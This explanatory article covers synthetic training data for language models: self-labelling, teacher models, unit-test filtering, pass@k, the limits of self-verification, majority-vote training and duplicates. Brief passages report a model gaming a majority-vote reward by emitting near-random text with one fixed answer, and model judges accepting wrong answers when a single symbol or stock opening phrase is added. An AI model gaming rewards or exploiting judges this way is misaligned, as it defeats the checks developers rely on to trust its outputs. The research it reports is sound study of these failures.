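# Checking synthetic training data: the limits of a model's own answers and the use of tests to filter generated code

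## How models come to be trained on answers that models wrote

Synthetic training data is material that a program generates and developers use to train a machine-learning model, alongside or in place of real-world material. The practice is older than chatbots. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) notes that translation researchers got extra sentence pairs by using a translation system to translate sentences from the target language back into the source language. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, generate synthetic text and computer code. A common kind of training example is the synthetic pair, which consists of an instruction and an answer, at least one of them written by a language model.

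Developers use such pairs late in a model's training. They first train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model can continue almost any text, but this is a different skill from doing what a user asks, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. When the examples are instructions with answers, developers call this instruction tuning.

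In the best-known early case, people wrote the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned its model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers the contractors had written. Later efforts were far larger, and *SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta used 10 million human-annotated examples for Llama 3.

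Nadăs and colleagues cite an estimate that having human workers mark 3,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative costs $221 to $300 and takes about 1,000 minutes, while GPT-3 can generate as many examples for $14.37 in 46 minutes. But a classifier trained on 6,000 GPT-3 examples reached 76% accuracy, compared with 88% for one trained on 3,000 human-labelled examples. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these prices and this accuracy gap don't describe current models.

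Human-written answers are even more expensive for code, because only a programmer can write a good answer to a programming question, while almost anyone can tell whether a review is kind. In *Code Llama*, a report on Meta's models for code, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) say they did without human feedback on such tasks because it would require professional developers. Chen, Arthur and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs*, add that human-written code contains the mistakes of programmers of varying skill, and that very little of it exists for some programming languages.

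### What training does with an answer

In machine learning, the label is the part of an example that training treats as the correct output. In an instruction-and-answer pair the label is the answer. Write x for the instruction and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the answer. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's internal numbers, θ, so as to make this quantity small:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

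Here p_θ(yₜ | …) is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the answer, given the instruction and the answer so far. Lowering L makes the written answer more probable.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. Suppose the instruction asks how many minutes there are in two and a half hours, and the answer in the data is 140. Training will make "140" more probable, just as it would have made the right answer, "150", more probable. A label is called "correct" because training uses it as the target, so someone has to make sure by other means that the answer is true.

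### Self-Instruct, the original loop

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, showed that a model could write both the instruction and the answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) lists their method first among the approaches that made synthetic data central to training after the initial stage.

1. The authors and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one example of it carried out. These formed the starting pool.
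2. For each prompt, the pipeline drew eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two from the model's earlier output. GPT-3 read them and produced new instructions.
3. GPT-3 then sorted each new instruction into classification (choosing from a short list of possible answers) or something else, and generated examples for it. Normally it wrote an input first and the output after. For classification it wrote the output first and then an input to fit, because the usual order gave lopsided data: for a task about spotting grammar errors, GPT-3 mostly produced grammatical sentences.
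4. Simple text filters removed instructions too similar to ones already in the pool, instructions containing words such as "image" or "graph" that point to tasks a text model cannot do, instructions of extreme length, and outputs that merely repeated the input. They also removed exact copies of an example, and examples with the same input but different outputs.
5. The surviving tasks joined the pool and the loop ran again, until there were 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples.
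6. The authors fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data, so the model learned from its own answers.

No step confirms that an answer is right. The rule about conflicting outputs comes closest, since two different answers to one sum cannot both be correct. But the rule does not identify which one is wrong, and it misses an error that appears only once. Writing the output first does not help either, because nobody checks that the input fits it. A manual check of 200 examples found many faulty outputs, but it was done to describe the data, not to clean it.

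The fine-tuned model was nonetheless much better. On 119 language tasks absent from its training, its score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model trained on human-written answers. Untuned GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and ran on past the point where it should have stopped. Even an example with a wrong fact in it can teach such a model to stay on the subject, put its answer in a certain form, and end it. Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation, noting that most of the faulty examples were still in the right format or partly correct. Faulty examples are less useful for a model that already answers in good form, since what it has left to learn is mostly substance.

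### The model's own answers, or a teacher's

Self-Instruct relies on self-labelling, which uses a model's own answers as the correct answers in its training data, with no outside check. The alternative is a teacher model, a different and usually stronger model whose answers developers use to train another. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) recounts that Stanford's Alpaca kept the Self-Instruct loop for the questions but took the answers from text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model. Wang and colleagues had already tried this by keeping their Self-Instruct instructions and inputs and having the stronger model rewrite every output. The resulting fine-tuned model did 10% better in human ratings.

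Teacher models soon supplied whole datasets for code. Chen and colleagues list Code Alpaca, with 20,000 instructions generated from 21 seed tasks; WizardCoder, with 78,000 instructions that a model had made progressively harder; and Magicoder, with 75,000 examples that ChatGPT wrote when given random snippets of open-source code.

A better teacher should make fewer mistakes, but Wei and colleagues point out that teacher models "can be wrong as well", and that the companies behind the strongest ones may forbid using their output to train other models. There may also be no stronger model available. Another problem is that a teacher's text can differ from what the student would write. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) blames much of the damage to a model's existing skills on fine-tuning with text the model would not have written itself. Its remedy is to show the model an expert's demonstration,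 let it produce its own version, and train it on that version.

Both sources remain in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes fine-tuning data taken partly from older versions of the developer's own model and partly from a model whose weights anyone can download. For *Fisher-R1* (2026), a project on statistical testing, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the teacher model and wrote 4,611 worked analyses.

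Self-labelling can raise scores even with almost no filtering. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, sampled one solution from a model for each of about 10,000 programming-contest problems, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and trained the same model on the rest. The share of newer contest problems that one 30-billion-parameter model solved at the first try rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. According to their explanation, the solutions need not be correct, because their sampling excluded unlikely tokens and training on such samples makes the model less likely to stray at points in a program where only one continuation makes sense.

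In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) got the opposite result for code with a smaller model and different sampling settings. Training on unfiltered answers made the model worse. So whether unchecked labels help seems to depend on the model and on how developers sample the answers. The gains that Zhang and colleagues explain come from something other than learning new correct answers.

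### Three kinds of check

A developer who wants to check the labels can have a language model judge them. In Lee and Liang's method, the model that wrote a solution also judges it through three rounds of prompts, each repeated up to five times, and the solution enters the data only if every verdict is favourable. The Palmyra pipeline also uses a model judge, a language model that rates or accepts an answer by reading it, without running anything. A model judge can be used on any subject and needs no answer key. However, Lee and Liang acknowledge that a model may produce a wrong solution, approve it, and then train on it.

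Text rules take fewer resources to run. Examples include the Self-Instruct filters and the removal of non-English answers from Beam's data. These rules check only the surface of the text, so they catch empty answers but miss false ones that are fluently written.

The remaining option is to check answers against a result from outside the model. The Fisher-R1 developers already knew the right decision for each of their statistical problems, so they could drop every analysis that reached the wrong one. After this and some format checks, 3,851 of the 4,611 analyses were left. Most questions don't come with an answer key, but for code, running it can serve as a substitute.

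### Unit tests and sandboxes

A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the output it should give. Here is a three-line function in the language Python, followed by one test:

```python
def add_one(numbers):
    result = [n + 1 for n in numbers]
    return result

assert add_one([1, 2, 3]) == [2, 3, 4]
```

The function takes a list of numbers and returns a list with one added to each. The assertion on the last line calls the function on 1, 2, 3 and compares the result with 2, 3, 4. Nothing visible happens if they match, but if they differ, Python stops with an error and the program that launched the test can record a failure. If a model had written `n + 2` by mistake, the function would have returned 3, 4, 5 and failed the test, however sensible the code looked to a reader.

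Tests also avoid a problem with comparing a program's text to a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that a program can differ from the reference solution in nearly every line and still do the same job, so textual similarity is poor evidence of whether a program is correct. They found that incorrect programs often scored higher on textual similarity than correct ones.

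In the example, Python does the arithmetic independently of the model, but the expected result, `[2, 3, 4]`, is only as reliable as whoever or whatever wrote it. In large synthetic datasets, that is usually a model too. For *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025), a model from the Qwen family wrote ten assertions for every question and solution. Such a test runs the code but checks its result against an answer written by a model, which may be wrong.

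Running code that nobody has read is also risky because the code may delete files or send data elsewhere. Developers therefore run it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment on the computer. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI built one that gave each program an imitation of the machine's resources and used firewall rules to block network connections that the experiment did not need.

### Pass@1 and the benchmarks

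Researchers use the same machinery to score models. Pass@1 is the share of benchmark problems that a model solves with a single attempt, where solving means passing all the tests. It belongs to a family, pass@k, that counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues had the model write n solutions to each problem, counted the c that passed, and averaged this expression over all problems:

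pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k solutions picked at random are all failures. For k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n, so a problem with 50 passing solutions out of 200 contributes 0.25. The score depends heavily on k. OpenAI's early code model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

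Those problems were HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) described HumanEval+, which they built after finding wrong programs that passed the original tests. It has the same tasks but about 80 times as many tests. One of the wrong programs was supposed to return the elements common to two lists in sorted order. It sorted them, then converted the result to a data type that does not preserve order, and the few original tests happened not to expose the error.

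*daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes MBPP as a set of 974 short tasks for entry-level programmers, with three tests each. MBPP+ increases the number of tests 35-fold, according to the *Benchmarks* page of EvalPlus, the team that made it. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, with about 17 tests per problem. Every problem carries its release date, so a tester can use only problems released after a model's training data ends, which the model cannot have memorised.

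These benchmarks are useful in experiments for comparing a model tuned on one dataset with the same model tuned on another, but they do not show how good models are in late 2026. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, notes that developers have changed their benchmarks as fast as their models. It lists 2026 systems at roughly 88% to 91% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a newer benchmark.

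## Wrong numbers and faulty logic, and why the model rarely catches them

To find out how many answers in a synthetic dataset are wrong, researchers draw a random sample and have people read it.

### What the audits found

Wang and colleagues report in *Self-Instruct* that one of them judged 200 instructions, each with one example. They found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct, and only 54% of the examples were sound in every part. Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, found nearly the same share of correct examples with a newer OpenAI model, text-davinci-002. They let the model vary freely when it wrote instructions and inputs, but had it choose the most likely token at every step of the output to favour accuracy. In their sample, 113 of 200 examples were correct. Of the other 87, 43 had a wrong output,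 35 had an input that did not fit the instruction, and nine had an instruction that made no sense.

Both audits are old, and current models would do much better on the same tasks, but where the errors occur is of more lasting interest. In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) read 800 examples, 200 from each of four synthetic datasets. They found more errors in closed questions, which have a specific, objective answer, than in open questions, which are creative or exploratory. Closed questions are easier to get wrong because a request for a capital city, unlike a request for a poem, has only one right answer. Das and colleagues add that models will give a wrong answer instead of admitting uncertainty.

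Audits from 2026 report far fewer errors, but developers had already filtered the data. People checked 150 tasks from *X-Coder* (2026), a set of synthetic programming-contest tasks, and found 87.3% of the chosen solutions correct, even though the pipeline had used tests to help choose them. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) covers 100 families of logic puzzles that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote, together with programs to solve them. The answers were right in 90 of the families. In three of the failures, all the solving programs agreed because they used the same flawed algorithm. This is a shared error, in which the answer and the check on it agree because they contain the same mistake.

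The error rate also depends on how hard the new material is. In *VeRA*'s (2026) audit, experts passed all 220 fresh variants of contest maths problems, but only 1,733 of the 2,299 problems (75%) that the pipeline had made harder. Another 454 passed after repair. *QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents and discards much of what its pipeline produces, has the cleanest data. Auditors sampled 200 of the remaining tasks and found 98% to 100% of the agents' recorded work correct. In a comparison with human verdicts, the pipeline's automatic checker made two errors in 110 verdicts, both times accepting a wrong answer.

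### Slips, bad plans and lucky answers

A wrong answer can come from an arithmetic slip or from faulty reasoning. Suppose a school buys 7 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 20. The correct working is 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 − 20 = 64. An arithmetic slip follows the right plan but miscalculates, as in 7 × 12 = 82, which leaves 62 pens. Faulty reasoning follows the wrong plan, even if the arithmetic is correct, for instance by adding the 20 pens to get 104. Two mistakes can also cancel, as in 7 × 12 = 74 and 74 − 20 = 64, which gives the right answer from wrong working.

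Language models make arithmetic slips because they write digits the way they write words, by predicting the next token, unless a developer connects them to a calculator. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) had large models of the GPT-3 generation write step-by-step solutions and trained much smaller models on them. On two sets of simple word problems, most of the small models' errors were miscalculations rather than bad reasoning. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, reasoning was the main problem, and the models mostly retrieved relevant facts but then failed to draw a conclusion from them. Irrelevant details in a question also led the small models into wrong reasoning.

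A longer solution has more steps that can go wrong. If each step is right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, a ten-step solution has no errors only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

Faulty reasoning is hardest to find when the final answer is right, because the solution still passes a check against the answer key. Ho and colleagues read solutions in which their teacher model had answered multiple-choice questions about dates correctly, and found that the reasoning was wrong in 28% of them. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time on this test, so luck can produce many correct answers.

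*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) reports a larger and more recent count. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. About 78% of the solutions had the right final answer. A program then recalculated the arithmetic in these, looked for numbers that contradicted earlier steps, and applied simple rules, such as that a count of people can't be negative. About 34% of the right-answer solutions failed. But the program recognises calculations by their typical wording, and if it finds none in a solution, it passes that solution's arithmetic, so it misses errors. It can also flag a quantity whose value legitimately changes a few steps later. The true share of right answers reached through faulty reasoning may therefore be higher or lower than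 34%.

Discarding solutions that have the right answer but faulty reasoning doesn't always help. Ho and colleagues trained small models on solutions to date problems. Models trained only on solutions whose reasoning a person had approved did 5% to 11% worse than models trained on every solution with a right answer, because the stricter filter left fewer examples. With equal numbers of examples, models trained on the approved solutions did 5% to 8% better.

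### What training on wrong answers does

A model probably learns the errors in its training data along with everything else. Comparing a model trained on human-written data with one trained on synthetic data is not a good test of this, because the two datasets will also differ in subject, length and style.

Das and colleagues therefore introduced errors on purpose. They took 10,000 examples from each of three datasets and corrupted half the answers. A program changed "True" to "False", altered multiple-choice answers and replaced numbers with random ones, while GPT-4 rewrote longer answers so that they no longer matched the instruction. They then fine-tuned Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, on the corrupted and intact versions and tested the results on questions from a separate human-written collection. With Super-Natural Instructions, a large set of tasks written by people, the model trained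 on the corrupted version did worse than the one trained on the intact version.

Half the examples in a 2022 dataset could realistically be faulty. But random errors are probably less harmful than a model's own. Random wrong numbers follow no pattern, whereas a model that misunderstands a type of question will repeatedly give the same wrong answer to it, and a model trained on that dataset is then consistently taught that answer.

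Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of consistent error in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. An attempt earned a reward if its final answer matched the label. The researchers replaced a share of the true labels with the wrong answer the model gave most often.

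With 30% of the labels wrong, most models did about as well as with clean labels. At 50%, Llama models got worse on maths and science, and so did a Qwen model on puzzles about graphs (networks of points and lines). Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science even with 70% of the labels wrong. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the Qwen models' earlier training, which included far more mathematics. On maths problems, Llama's rewards during training rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong labels, so it was fitting false answers about as easily as true ones.

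So one round of training on imperfect data can do little harm, or even help. In Zhang's experiment, the model went through five rounds, each time writing new solutions and then training on a selection of them. The table shows its percentage accuracy on GSM8K test problems.

| Solutions used for training | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per problem, unchecked | 80.5 | 82.1 | 78.1 | 73.2 |
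| Those with the model's most common answer | 80.5 | 84.0 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| Those with the right final answer | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 85.8 |
| Those with the right answer and working that passed the program's checks | 80.5 | 84.2 | 88.2 | 91.0 |

Without a check, accuracy rose slightly and then fell below its starting point. On a harder set of problems not used in training, it fell from 45.5% to 41.4%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the unchecked data had only about a sixth as many examples as the two sets that Zhang selected by final answer. This could explain a smaller gain, but it does not readily explain a loss that grows with every round. Solutions with the right final answer, which can be reached by luck, stopped helping after the third round, while solutions with sound working kept raising accuracy.

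Surprisingly, the method in the second row comes within a point of the one that uses an answer key, even though it doesn't use one itself. Whether a model can clean its own data therefore depends on how it checks the answers and which questions it is checking.

### The gap between generating and verifying

People often find it easier to check an answer, such as a completed crossword, than to produce one. If the same were true of a language model, it could write many answers, keep the ones it judged correct, and train on those.

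Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity. Let J(f) be the average score of the answers that a model f writes, which for questions with one right answer is simply the share it gets right. Let a model g check these answers, and let f[g] stand for the answers after the check, with the rejected ones removed. Then

gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

This is the generation–verification gap. When f and g are the same model, it measures how much that model's own judgement improves its answers before any training. Song and colleagues use the same formula for checks that weight answers differently instead of removing any.

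*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checks, cites a model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of maths problems. If this judge examines 100 answers, of which 70 are right, it keeps about 59 right answers and 10 wrong ones. About 85% of the remaining answers are then right, a gap of 15 points over the original 70%. If the judge instead accepts 80% of the wrong answers and still rejects 16.2% of the right ones, it keeps about 59 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 71% are right and the gap is only one point. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often produces no gap, even if it rejects many answers.

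Song and colleagues measured the gap for models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers to each question. The models checked their own answers in several ways, including labelling each answer correct or incorrect, giving reasons and a score from 1 to 10, and comparing answers in pairs, as in a knock-out tournament.

Almost none of these methods helped the smallest models. Larger models did benefit, and with some methods the gain, as a share of the possible improvement, grew steadily with the amount of computing used to train the model. But the gains were small in absolute terms. For Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters, each method alone made the retained answers 2.1 to 2.5 points more accurate. Keeping only the answers that passed all three checks raised accuracy by 3.65 points, which suggests that the checks catch partly different errors.

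### Self-review and self-scoring

In self-review, a developer shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 models and nine tests, from school maths to general knowledge. They measured verifier gain, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers, which amounts to the gap that Song and colleagues defined. They compared the gain when models checked their own answers, answers from other models of the same family, and answers from models of other families.

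Models gained the least from checking their own answers, and better solvers did not gain more from it. Better solvers were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came from themselves or a closely related model. The more similar two models' answers were, the less one model gained from the other's check.

This is to be expected if solving a problem and checking the solution draw on the same abilities. A model that misreads "how many more" as "how many in total" when it solves a problem will probably misread it again when it reviews the solution, and so miss the error. If the model made a mistake because it didn't know a fact, it still won't know that fact when it checks the answer.

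*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that a general tendency to accept nearly everything, whoever wrote it, does not fully explain why models miss their own errors, at least on questions about medical images. The researchers gave six models only wrong answers, some their own and some from other models, and adjusted statistically for each model's general leniency. All six still accepted their own errors more often than those of others. The researchers allow that familiarity of style may play a part alongside shared blind spots.

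The result of a check also depends on the method the model uses. *SVSR* (2026) compared solving the problem again with looking for a contradiction. Solving again was more accurate overall but strongly biased towards confirming the answer already given, while looking for contradictions was more balanced. *SVSR* attributes the bias to the earlier reasoning, which the model can still see when it starts its second attempt.

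*When Verification Fails* (2026) offers a different explanation, arguing that most training tasks reward a model for finding some evidence for an answer, and few require it to confirm that every condition holds. GPT-4o-mini gave better reasons for rejecting its own answers to contest maths and graduate-level science questions when the researchers told it to check the conditions more strictly.

Scores have a similar weakness. When Song and colleagues asked models to rate their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model they plotted. If most answers get full marks, the scores can hardly separate good answers from bad ones. The model's confidence is no better. Rahman and colleagues rewarded models for being certain of their answers, and performance collapsed in every setting they tried.

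A judge's approval can also depend on features that have nothing to do with correctness. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which a single symbol, or a stock phrase for opening a solution, was enough to get approval. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of wrong answers on average when these tricks were used, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Some judges are too strict instead. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of right ones, so a developer using it would lose much of the usable data.

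Some developers have the model choose between two of its own answers, and train it on the choice. In *J-Zero* (2026), a model generates questions, answers them, and labels which of two answers is better. The developers showed the pairs to an outside judge, Claude Opus 4.8. For one type of pair, the judge agreed with 87.9% of the labels at first and about 66% later, where chance would give 50%. For another type, the labels favored answers that the model had assembled by splitting a problem into parts. The judge agreed with only 21.1% of these labels in the first round, so most of them were the wrong way round.

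Self-correction also has the model rewrite its answer after reviewing it. Zhang cites a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that language models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback, and Lu and colleagues list several other studies that cast doubt on self-correction. If the model seldom finds the error during review, it has little basis for fixing it.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

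A majority vote needs no judge. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the most common final answer becomes the label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument for it. If each of N answers is right with probability p, and the answers are independent of one another, then for an odd number of votes

P(majority right) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N

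with C(N, k) as in the formula for pass@k. Take three votes and p = 0.7. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is right 78.4% of the time. With fifteen votes the figure would be about 95%, and as long as p is above one half it approaches 100% as the votes increase.

If three answers are each right 70% of the time and their errors always coincide, a majority vote is also right 70% of the time.

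Errors can coincide even when the model samples each answer separately, because some questions are harder for it than others. Suppose a model gets half of the questions right 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, for an average of 70%. If we count a vote of three as right only when at least two answers are right, voting raises accuracy on the easy half to 99.3% and lowers it on the hard half to 42.5%. The average becomes 70.9%, so voting adds less than one point overall and makes the labels worse on the questions where the model was already least accurate.

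Real votes do somewhat better than this when the wrong answers differ from one another, because the right answer can then win with less than half the votes. The label is right if the model gives the correct answer more often than any other. Drawing more samples shows more reliably which answer is most common, but it doesn't change whether that answer is correct.

### Training on the majority answer

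Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the vote as a reward. At each step a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. The most common answer to a problem became its label, and reinforcement learning rewarded the answers that matched it, so the labels changed as the model did.

At first this worked about as well as training with the true answers. At its peak, the method roughly doubled the starting model's average score on three sets of contest problems it hadn't trained on. On two of the three training sets, the peak score matched that of a run with true answers.

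On the largest training set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then began to fall, while the run with true answers kept improving. The same thing happened on another set when training went through the problems more than twice. The reward rose sharply just as accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues found that the model's output had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. A model that gives one answer to everything always agrees with itself, so it always earns the full reward, and this can be easier to learn than solving the problems.

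*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that, for a single question, rewarding a model's most common answer drives the probability of that answer towards 1, whether or not it is true. A model that starts out answering the question correctly 60% of the time therefore becomes reliably right. If its most common answer is wrong, it learns to give that answer reliably and loses the correct answers it used to produce occasionally.

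Others have seen the same collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a sharp decline under majority-vote training for three Qwen models. Rahman and colleagues found that only models with extra training in mathematics improved. A general Qwen model improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output.

Shafayat and colleagues propose stopping training when accuracy peaks, which a developer can detect by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers. This preserves the gains, but training then depends on an outside check.

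Fine-tuning in separate rounds appears to do less harm. In each round of Zhang's experiment, the model trained once on fixed solutions that matched its majority answer. Its accuracy reached 86.1% in the third round and fell only to 85.1% by the fifth. School maths also suits voting, because the model initially solved four in five problems, so its most common answer to most problems was presumably correct.

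The labels get worse faster when the model also writes the questions. Developers usually make these systems produce harder questions as the model improves, so the model ends up voting on questions near the limit of its ability. *AERO* (2026) compared majority labels on self-written problems with the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and by the last of five rounds only 35.06% agreed. Because DeepSeek-R1 also makes mistakes, this figure only estimates the labels' accuracy. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports smaller declines for two other systems, from 79% to 63% for R-Zero and from 72% to 61% over three rounds for VisPlay.

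### Where self-checks do work

The case for self-checks is strongest where checking is easier than solving. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains from verification in mathematics and logic, where a reader can follow the steps. But when Song and colleagues tested four Qwen-2 models on trivia, self-checking never improved accuracy by a full point, although the largest model answered 41% of the questions correctly. To check a treaty's date, a model needs the same fact it needed to answer the question.

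A task can be easy to check in principle but still too hard for a model to check if it hasn't learned how. Anyone can check a finished Sudoku grid by looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of them, and filtering by its own judgement raised accuracy by 17 points, so about a quarter of the answers it kept were right. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing from filtering.

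Some synthetic data comes close to the favourable case. In *TarGEN* (Gupta, Scaria and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT was given a label and wrote a text to fit it, such as a pair of sentences in which the second follows from the first. It then reviewed the finished examples and changed the labels that seemed wrong. A small model trained on the corrected data did 5.9% better on average than one trained on the uncorrected data. Writing a sentence that follows from another is a different task from deciding whether it does, so a model that makes a mistake in writing won't necessarily repeat it when checking.

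Training can also make models better at checking solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after such training, and that the skill carried over to other models' solutions. Stronger judges also tend to lose less accuracy on hard items. According to *Checking the Checkers*, general language models lose about 20 points on these items, while the best systems lose about 8. The same review found, however, that larger judges are not reliably better at resisting the trick phrases.

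Majority votes become more useful when the developer drops questions on which the answers disagree. On every benchmark in *MILES* (2026), labels from questions with strong agreement were more accurate than majority labels over the whole set. When the developers then used an answer key to remove the remaining wrong labels, the final accuracy was about the same. A small amount of error in these labels seems to do little harm, at least in MILES, which uses them to learn which stored instructions to give a model.

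The order of the questions can help too. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a method that begins with easy questions and moves on to harder ones as the model improves. The accuracy of its labels rose over three rounds, whereas AERO's fell. The two systems differ in several ways, but it seems important that the questions do not get harder faster than the model improves.

Even successful self-training tends to level off. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds for both large and small models. The answers also became less varied. The models became more likely to produce a correct answer within a few attempts but less likely to produce one within many, perhaps because filtering had removed rare correct answers along with the wrong ones. *RemoteZero* (2026), a system that learns to locate things in aerial and satellite images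 without labels, improved from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds but gained only half a point in the last. The gains continued when its developers kept adding new images, so the limit comes partly from using a fixed supply of questions.

The model's earlier training also matters. Rahman and colleagues took a Llama model that had not improved when trained on weak labels and first fine-tuned it on worked solutions with correct final answers. Majority-vote training then improved it, and did so more if the model had also been trained on a large amount of mathematical text beforehand. The self-labelling succeeded here, but it built on data that had already passed an outside check.

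Strong models do not always gain more from reviewing their own work, and Song and colleagues seem to disagree with Lu and colleagues on this point. Lu and colleagues suggest that a second review by the same model adds little because newer reasoning models already check themselves while they solve a problem. Any error that remains is one the model has already missed. They searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The same strong models brought larger gains when they checked answers from a different model family.

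## Duplicate and near-duplicate examples

A synthetic dataset can have a correct answer to every question and still teach a model very little, because many of the questions are the same. These repeats are either exact copies or near-duplicates, which set the same task with different wording, names or numbers.

### Why a model repeats itself

A language model gives some continuations of a prompt a much higher probability than others, so these recur when a developer samples the same prompt many times. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The rest included 36 other comparisons, such as a pickpocket and a glacier, but most were rare.

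Drawing more samples is therefore an inefficient way to get variety. Suppose a model writes programming tasks, and ten common tasks each have an 8% chance of coming up, while 200 rare ones each have a 0.1% chance. A thousand samples will contain each common task about 80 times but only about 126 of the rare ones, or about 136 different tasks in all. A second thousand will add only about 47 new ones. Developers can also get variety by raising the temperature, a setting that increases the model's chance of choosing unlikely tokens. But many tokens are unlikely because they are wrong, so a high temperature also produces more mistakes and eventually nonsense.

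Prompts add to the repetition when they all draw on a few seed tasks. Each Self-Instruct prompt includes six human-written examples from a pool of 175 seed tasks, so each task appears about 34 times, on average, in a thousand prompts. Code Alpaca used 21 seed tasks and generated roughly 950 instructions for each one.

Wang and colleagues also put two of the model's own instructions in each prompt to make the data more varied, but this can make the data less varied. If the model tends to write sorting exercises, many of them enter the pool, the pipeline draws them more often as examples, and the model writes still more. The fixed share of human-written examples and the filter on similar instructions slow this loop. Even so, 80 verb-object pairs accounted for 14% of the final instructions.

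*OpenCodeInstruct* attributes duplicates to small seed sets and weak generating models, and tests the effect of seed set size. It compares 2.5 million examples generated from a small collection of LeetCode problems with 2.5 million generated from 25,443 contest problems. With the larger seed set, a Llama model's score on HumanEval+ rose from 65.9% to 69.5%, and a Qwen model's rose from 76.8% to 79.3%. The Qwen model did not improve on MBPP. The two collections also differ in content, so size may not explain the whole improvement.

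### Copies pass every test

Checking the answers does not remove duplicates. A test filter, which runs generated code on tests and drops what fails, examines one example at a time, so a thousand copies of a correct function that adds up a list would all pass. The filter can even reduce variety if code for unusual tasks fails more often. Model judges and answer keys don't catch duplicates either when they assess each example separately.

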